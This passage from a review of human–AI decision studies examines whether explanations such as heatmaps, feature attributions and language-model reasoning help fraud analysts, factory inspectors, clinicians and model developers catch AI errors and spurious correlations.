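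An explanation's format matters less than whether it lets people verify the AI's answer. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm it. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the last paragraph may call the film terrible. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on future events.

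An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI identifies the right category for an image only 10% of the time, but the user can always tell when it is right. A user who is right 80% of the time without help accepts those answers and works out the rest, scoring 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Fok and Weld tested the rule against 29 results from published studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice, the person and AI together did better than either alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24. There was one in the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, but it also appeared when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence score.

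The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and without random assignment, those differences could explain the pattern. And because Fok and Weld's standard is synergy, they count Lai and Tan's heatmap as a failure, even though it raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

Guo and colleagues reject the rule because, in their view, it assumes that an explanation can help only by revealing the answer directly. They argue that an explanation can also help people make better use of the information they already have. For instance, a warning that the AI is often wrong doesn't verify any single answer, but it may lead a doctor to give more weight to her own examination of the patient.

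This is a good objection to the claim that explanations are useful only if they allow checking. Lai and Tan told people how accurate the AI was, which gave them no way to check its answers but raised their accuracy by nearly 13 points. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim about synergy, because these people still did worse than the AI. The confidence scores on the beer reviews are a better counterexample because they did produce synergy, although Fok and Weld would not count them as the kind of explanation their rule covers. Neither re-analysed experiment includes an explanation that clearly added synergy without making answers easier to check.

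### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested the role of checking in over-reliance. They argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

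Across five studies, 731 people tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. In most of the studies, a simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilots. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall.

In the first study, the drawn path made no difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve. On 25 by 25 mazes, the estimate favoured the path but was too uncertain to support a conclusion. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only its answer. They were also more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

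The other studies changed the effort and the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same path but were tedious to follow, and they reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate could be a few per cent.
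- People over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one. With an AI that was wrong on a quarter of the mazes in this study, catching every mistake was worth about 12 cents a maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

The written directions contained the same information as the drawn path and in principle allowed the same check, but checking them took too much work. Designers therefore have to consider how long a check takes as well as whether it is possible. This may also help explain why highlights did so little for product reviews. People took only about 17 seconds to judge a review, and anyone who wants to be sure the highlights are fair has to read the whole review anyway.

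These explanations were better than any a real system is likely to offer, because they exposed every mistake the simulated AI made. A real AI can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. The maze results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance under good conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

A language model's explanation can help when it cites a source that the user can open. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could make people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Explanations without such sources can do harm. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Si and colleagues found that people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong.

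## Fraud analysts, factory workers and clinicians: tests with professionals

Most participants in the experiments were students or paid online workers, who knew little about the task and lost almost nothing by getting it wrong. Professionals might make better use of explanations, because they know enough to notice when an AI's reasons make no sense. Their employers also care about specific results, such as money lost to fraud, which may not improve even when accuracy does. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts led to different conclusions, but the experiments differed in several ways, including what they measured.

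### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 orders

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose AI model gives every order a risk score. The retailer automatically accepts low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and analysts decide the uncertain ones.

Three professional analysts reviewed past orders from this uncertain group in three stages. In the first stage they saw only the order details, such as the addresses and the time since the customer's last order. The second stage added the score, and the third added an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six facts that influenced the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the lists. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

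| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| The same, plus LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| The same, plus TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| The same, plus SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

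The analysts decided 15 seconds faster with the score, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, almost to the level of guessing. Jesus and colleagues count this fall as significant (p = 0.08) because they set their threshold at 0.1, twice the usual 0.05. All three kinds of explanation restored some of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was significant. The analysts were still most accurate without the AI's help.

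The analysts missed most of the fraud at every stage because they accepted about three quarters of the orders or more. Accepting that many would be sensible at work, where a far smaller share of the orders they review is fraudulent. The sample's artificially high fraud rate probably made experienced analysts look much worse at their job than they are.

### The same analysts with a dollar measure

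Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but new orders. They made five main changes:

- About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, which is the real rate.
- The analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
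- Each arm had 500 orders.
- Two extra arms showed fake explanations. One listed random facts about the order, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.
- The main measure of a good decision was money.

The money measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Let B be the total price of the legitimate orders that the analysts blocked, F the total price of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L the total price of all the legitimate orders. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after consulting the analysts,

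regret = (0.8B + 3F) / 4L.

A legitimate order is worth four times its price, because a customer who stays will probably spend another three times that price in future. Blocking one costs 0.8 times its price, because the retailer loses the sale half the time (0.5), since some customers pay another way, and loses a tenth of the customers for good (0.1 × 3 = 0.3). Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, which covers the goods, the card processors' charges and the further fraud that a careless shop attracts.

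Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it can be badly misleading when fraud is uncommon. Suppose 100 orders cost $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. Someone who approved all of them would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm of this experiment. But their regret would be (3 × $1,500) / (4 × $8,500), or about 13%, worse than in any arm.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Passed on | Seconds per order |
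|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| The same, plus SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| The same, plus TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| The same, plus LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| The same, plus random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
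| The same, plus irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03) but didn't clearly reduce the money lost. The analysts made the cheaper mistake, blocking a legitimate order, less often, but they caught about the same share of the fraud.

The score did save time, 28 seconds per order in the table. Those times include a ten-minute penalty for each order an analyst passed on, and about 22 of the 28 seconds were saved because analysts with the score passed on fewer than half as many. The retailer also judges analysts by their speed, so the score was useful even though it did not measurably improve decisions in dollar terms.

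Compared with the score alone, explanations made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the share of orders passed on. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds an order (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). The analysts decided about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones.

However, the analysts were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, and rated the information far lower. With the real explanations, they said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone, so a survey of these users would have favoured the explanations.

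### Which changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues, who they say found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Jesus and colleagues actually reported that the gain was not significant. The results differ more on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

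That reversal appears in plain accuracy, so the new measure cannot explain it. Explanations would still have looked better than the score alone if the first experiment had been measured in dollars. Applying the dollar formula to its error rates, and assuming 15% fraud and orders of equal price, gives regret of about 11.6% with the order details, 13.8% with the score, and between 11.5% and 12.4% with the three kinds of explanation.

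The main change was in the score-only arm, the baseline for explanations, where analysts had the worst results of the first experiment and the lowest regret of the second. The poor result came from only 200 orders and may have been partly chance. The unrealistic amount of fraud could also have made the score harder to use, since the analysts had learned what a given score means in a setting with much less fraud. Either way, the first experiment compared explanations with an unusually weak baseline.

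The new measure did affect the conclusion about the score itself, which would have looked like a clear success on accuracy alone.

The second experiment is also limited, because with 15% fraud each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The margin of error on a difference in the share of fraud caught is therefore roughly 16 points. That share fell from 49% with the score alone to about 39% with the real explanations. The drop could be due to chance, or the explanations could have done serious harm. They could also have produced a moderate benefit in dollars.

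Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession, although the retailer had no others available. The researchers randomised the orders, but every analyst went through the arms in the same sequence. SHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, so the analysts may have learned to skip the lists by the end. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the listed facts compared with past decisions, and for a screen that used these explanations to direct attention to the relevant details.

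### Heatmaps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found clear benefits in two pre-registered experiments with professionals. Each participant saw either an AI score alone or the same score plus a heatmap throughout.

In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had faults such as a missing or wrong component. Everyone saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a score from 0 (almost certainly faulty) to 100 (almost certainly fine). The heatmap coloured the places where the board seemed to differ from a good one. The analysis included 48 of the 56 workers who took part. It left out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, but including them did not change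 the conclusions.

In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The heatmap marked the regions that had most influenced the AI's score.

Because most images were normal, Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of faulty images that people identified and the percentage of normal images that they passed.

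| Task and measure | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Circuit boards: faults found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Circuit boards: correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Circuit boards: wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
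| X-rays: correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| X-rays: wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (p = 0.001) and 4.7 points among the radiologists (p = 0.01). The true effects probably lie between 3 and 12 points in the factory and between 1 and 8 points for the radiologists, based on the reported standard errors. People took about 5 seconds per board and 10 seconds per X-ray, and heatmaps did not slow them down.

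The radiologists found the same share of lesions with the heatmap as with the score alone, so they improved only on healthy X-rays. The averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of healthy X-rays with the score alone, and in 23% with the heatmap. That reduction could spare many patients an unnecessary scan.

The heatmap also did not clearly help the clinicians catch the AI's errors. With it, they overruled wrong advice less often, which is a sign of over-reliance, while the factory workers overruled wrong advice more often. The AI's overall scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so one unusual image could change either rate considerably.

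### Why these heatmaps helped

A low score means a board may have a fault, but the factory worker still has to search the whole board for it. A heatmap shows where to look, so the worker can compare that spot with the photograph of a good board and see whether a component is missing or there is just some dust. This fits Fok and Weld's rule that explanations help when they let people check the answer. The fraud analysts had no equivalent check. They might see from a list that an unusual address had raised the score, but plenty of honest customers have unusual addresses.

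In a follow-up, Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to online workers with no experience of the job. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not far below the 7.7 points for Siemens staff. Senoner and colleagues stress that expertise lets professionals compare an explanation with what they know, but it appears not to have been essential here. The heatmap and the reference photograph together seem to have made the check easy for almost anyone.

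The factory workers who saw only the score could also have done better without a heatmap. They did worse than the AI alone, and nobody had told them how accurate it was. If they had rejected every board with a score below 90, the cut-off in their instructions, they would have reached 95.6%, within a point of the heatmap group. Telling them that the score was nearly always right might have achieved much of the same gain. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, a statement like this raised accuracy as much as a heatmap did. Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments included a group that was told this, or a group that saw random heatmaps.

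A factory that already shows its inspectors a bare score still has good reason to try adding a heatmap, particularly if faults are small and easy to recognise once found. It is less certain how many more faults the inspectors will find. Faults and lesions made up 14% of the images in these experiments, much more than professionals normally see, and people may search less carefully when nearly everything is normal.

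### A biased model for patients who cannot breathe

Regulators hope that explanations will also protect people from a faulty model. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, calls for clinicians to be able to review the reasoning behind an AI's output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this hope with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

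Each clinician read online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with an AI model's ratings of the three diagnoses. The ratings came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

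One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and in one example they marked areas outside the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap would have had good reason to ignore the rating.

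| Help from the AI | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, so the standard model raised their accuracy a little and the biased one lowered it by much more. According to The Hospitalist, the drop came mostly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

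With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval: −2.7 to 7.2). Even the top of that interval would offset less than two thirds of the 11.3 points lost. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, which is also too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size.

A hospital cares about the average effect across good and bad predictions. If the point estimates are right, AI advice without heatmaps would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of it was biased in this way. With heatmaps, that threshold would be about 33%. Explanations might therefore make a flawed system somewhat safer on average, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

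Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is meant to convey as well as what it shows. Someone who has never learned how these models fail may see colour on the ribs and assume the AI has detected something subtle. A heatmap can also reveal that the AI based its diagnosis on a bad reason without revealing the right diagnosis, since an 80-year-old may well have pneumonia even if the AI's reason for saying so was bad. The clinician then has to judge the case alone while the AI's confident wrong answer is still on the screen.

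Senoner and colleagues offer a different reason for the small benefit with the standard model. Every clinician who saw heatmaps saw biased ones too, and these strange pictures may have reduced their trust in the good ones. This is possible, but the results can't settle it because nobody in the experiment saw only the standard model. The tasks also differed. A heatmap that marks a lesion is nearly enough to tell whether there is one, while identifying the cause of respiratory failure also requires the patient's history and laboratory results. The online format was another limitation, since clinicians at a bedside can examine the patient or order another test.

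### Reasons from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, affected diagnoses by 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 difficult cases published as puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups: no AI, a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

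| Help from the AI | Gain over no AI, in points | 95% interval | AI's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% |

Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation scored 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer (p = 0.04). This comparison comes closest to isolating the explanation's effect, but asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the short answer. One extra correct diagnosis could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points even if the explanation had no effect.

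When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step arm still did better than the short-answer arm (p = 0.016). They also analysed only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in every arm. Accuracy on these was 94% with steps and 90% with the short answer, and they found no significant effect. However, this second check left out the cases where the arms differed most, and scores were so high that there was little room to improve. A benefit of a few percentage points is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

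Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the steps and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer, which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that the steps helped them spot the AI's mistakes. When the top diagnosis in the list of five was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Seeing several named options may have stopped them from thinking of others. The list was three times as long as the short answer and may have been worse than it.

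Even the short answer averaged 63 words and could include some reasons, so the experiment compares more explanation with less. It also mixes the effects of better diagnoses and better explanations. This may not matter to a hospital choosing how to prompt a model, because it would get both. To find out whether doctors benefit from reading the reasons, a developer would need to hold the diagnosis fixed and vary only the text.

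### Brain scans and skin disease

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested the effect of explanations separately from that of the AI's answers. They asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees whether 50 head scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan.

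The participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Annotations made them reject correct advice less often and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. As on the circuit boards, an annotation shows the reader where to look for something an expert can recognise.

The benefit of annotations alone is harder to estimate. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. But that figure compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it includes the effect of the advice itself. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, which helps explain why rejecting its advice did more harm than accepting it.

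A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* had less favourable results for experts. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), MIT researchers and colleagues compared an AI prediction alone with predictions supported by similar images, heatmaps or a language model's explanation. Members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and all three kinds of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI more. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions and did best with the prediction alone.

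Expertise may not be the reason explanations appeared to help novices and hinder experts, because the two groups did different tasks. The Siemens inspectors gained at least as much from heatmaps as the online workers did. In the skin study, a language model's explanations made members of the public more confident even when its answer was wrong. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians' confidence also rose slightly when they saw explanations (p = 0.014), but their estimates did not clearly improve.

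People in the skin study relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The researchers therefore suggest that clinicians commit to a first diagnosis before the AI shows them anything. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the harm from showing a model's weights disappeared when people estimated house prices themselves first. Committing first takes time, however, and a hospital would also have to check that clinicians don't stick with a wrong first diagnosis when the AI is right.

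## Model developers: finding faults in a model

Clinicians and fraud analysts use explanations to judge individual cases. Developers hope to use them earlier, to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. A model can do well in testing by relying on a misleading clue, which researchers call a spurious signal. For example, if most X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital's scanner, the model might learn to recognise the scanner, and it would keep scoring well until somebody used it elsewhere. In principle, a developer who sees which parts of the input drive the predictions will notice the problem.

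### Wolves, huskies and snow

The familiar example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a pale area at the bottom.

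The researchers built this fault into the classifier on purpose, to test whether people would notice it, so LIME did not discover it. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Eight predictions were right, and the classifier mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
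|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but without a control group, part of it could come from seeing the same photographs twice. Students may also have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer missed something, and nearly half had thought of the snow unaided. They never judged a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations made them better at spotting a bad one or just more suspicious.

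Another experiment in the same paper had a firmer outcome, the accuracy of a text classifier. The classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, but it had learned to rely on clues such as authors' names and was only 57% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. Online workers with no machine-learning expertise read LIME's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took the workers under 11 minutes in total, the new classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. People can clearly improve a model this way, but no group picked out words by reading the messages alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

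### Six problems in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether working data scientists could use two common tools to find faults in a model. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they often encountered, then built those problems into an exercise where a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they knew the right answers. Some later audits of language models use planted behaviours for the same reason.

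Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored the data and a model with one tool, assigned at random. Six used InterpretML's generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the user can inspect each one. The other five used SHAP, one of the methods from the fraud experiments, on a more complicated model. Six of the questions they answered gave them a chance to mention a problem, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

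| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Would a model of 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
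| Too few examples | Could 20 wrong predictions show how to improve the model? | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average. Most found the last two, which call for general caution more than careful reading of a plot. The other four were in the data itself, and participants had 44 opportunities to find them but did so only 11 times.

The participants were nonetheless confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two, by contrast, made little use of the tools.

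Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw manipulated plots, in which swapped labels made the least important inputs look like the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment.

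Fewer than 6% of people accurately described what the score axis meant on any of the three kinds of plot. This was a demanding test, and some of the others gave partly right answers or repeated the axis title. But on each kind of plot, about half showed no understanding of the axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than people who used SHAP.

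These results show that people with the tools missed many faults and misread the plots. Random assignment also makes the comparisons between the tools, and between genuine and manipulated plots, fairly trustworthy. But neither study had a group without a tool, so they can't show whether the tools helped. Without a tool, the eleven data scientists might have found an average of one and a half problems, in which case the tools helped them find one more, or three and a half, in which case the tools made them miss one. The plots may not have caused the over-trust either, since people who were keen to deploy the model after seeing them might have been just as keen after seeing only its accuracy.

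### A later experiment with a control arm

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison in a pre-registered experiment with 119 practitioners. It used the same census data, with the false ages and the redundant education input. Two arms had static plots from the additive model or SHAP, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-if Tool. The control arm had a programming notebook without a built-in explanation tool.

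People with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. They had hoped interactive tools would encourage more careful thought, but people using those tools also gave inaccurate answers and found that the work took more effort.

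The control group had some access to explanations. Their notebook included code for ranking the inputs by importance and a link to a program that explains single predictions. The experiment therefore compares ready-made plots with analysis that people had to do themselves, and doing the analysis may be why they understood the data. The control task was also the hardest, and a hard task can lead less persistent people to drop out, which makes those who remain look better. Kaur and colleagues added hints to limit this.

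### Whether a heatmap contains the fault

A developer can miss a fault because the explanation shows no sign of it, or because they see the sign but don't act on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) studied both possibilities.

Researchers put every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave it backgrounds with no animal, it chose the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time. They then compared heatmaps from 15 feature attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that marked only the background, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. With a lenient version of the ideal, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. With a strict version, most were between 0.44 and 0.70, though two methods scored below 0.1. Most of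 the heatmaps therefore contained evidence of the network's reliance on the background.

Other faults were much harder to see in the heatmaps. When the researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, heatmaps for those images looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Some methods also produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers reset the network's upper layers to random values. A developer would be unlikely to find these faults from such heatmaps, however carefully they studied them.

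### Whether people act on what they see

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with machine-learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One faulty model had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background.

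| Heatmap method | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, model trained on fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model well below the sound one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher. For every method, most people said the heatmap for the faulty model had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model.

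People rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because those models' predictions were plainly wrong, which people could see without a heatmap. A model that relies on backgrounds is harder to catch because its predictions can be right as long as the backgrounds stay the same. Even the low ratings for this model may not be due to the heatmaps, since the study had no arm without them and participants could have noticed that every dog of one breed stood in front of the same canyon.

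### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In the husky example, the researchers knew about the snow before they produced the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class.

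To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched. If f is the model, x an image, c the signal and j the class that goes with it, the spurious score is

P[f(x with c added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j].

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for some signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

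They then tested whether heatmaps could distinguish the two kinds of model. The next table shows how similar the heatmap for an image with a tag is to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
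| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs the two cases hardly differed, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the model relied on it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35.

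A heatmap can mark a tag only on an image that has one, and a developer who doesn't suspect tags may never examine such an image. The researchers found similar problems with two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", but the user has to propose the concept and supply examples. Influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction, and tags stand out in the ranking only if the user starts from an image with a tag.

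In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5 on whether they would recommend deploying them. The researchers randomly chose whom to tell about possible spurious signals. This experiment did have a control condition, in which people saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
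|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about the fault, because none led them to reject the faulty model conclusively, which is a strict standard. Compared with the control condition, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating by a statistically significant one point and left the sound model's median unchanged. These explanations seem to have shifted people's ratings in the right direction. A rating of 3 may not stop a release, but it could prompt another check. Influence functions lowered the median for both models, which looks more like general suspicion.

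Telling people about spurious signals did not help those who saw only the model's predictions. Among those who saw TCAV explanations, it lowered the faulty model's median rating to 2, the only clear rejection in the experiment. This suggests that explanations are better for confirming a fault people already suspect than for leading them to suspect one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. A good score would mean that the explanation contains useful evidence, but researchers would still need to test whether developers notice and act on it.

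### Heatmaps that contain the answer

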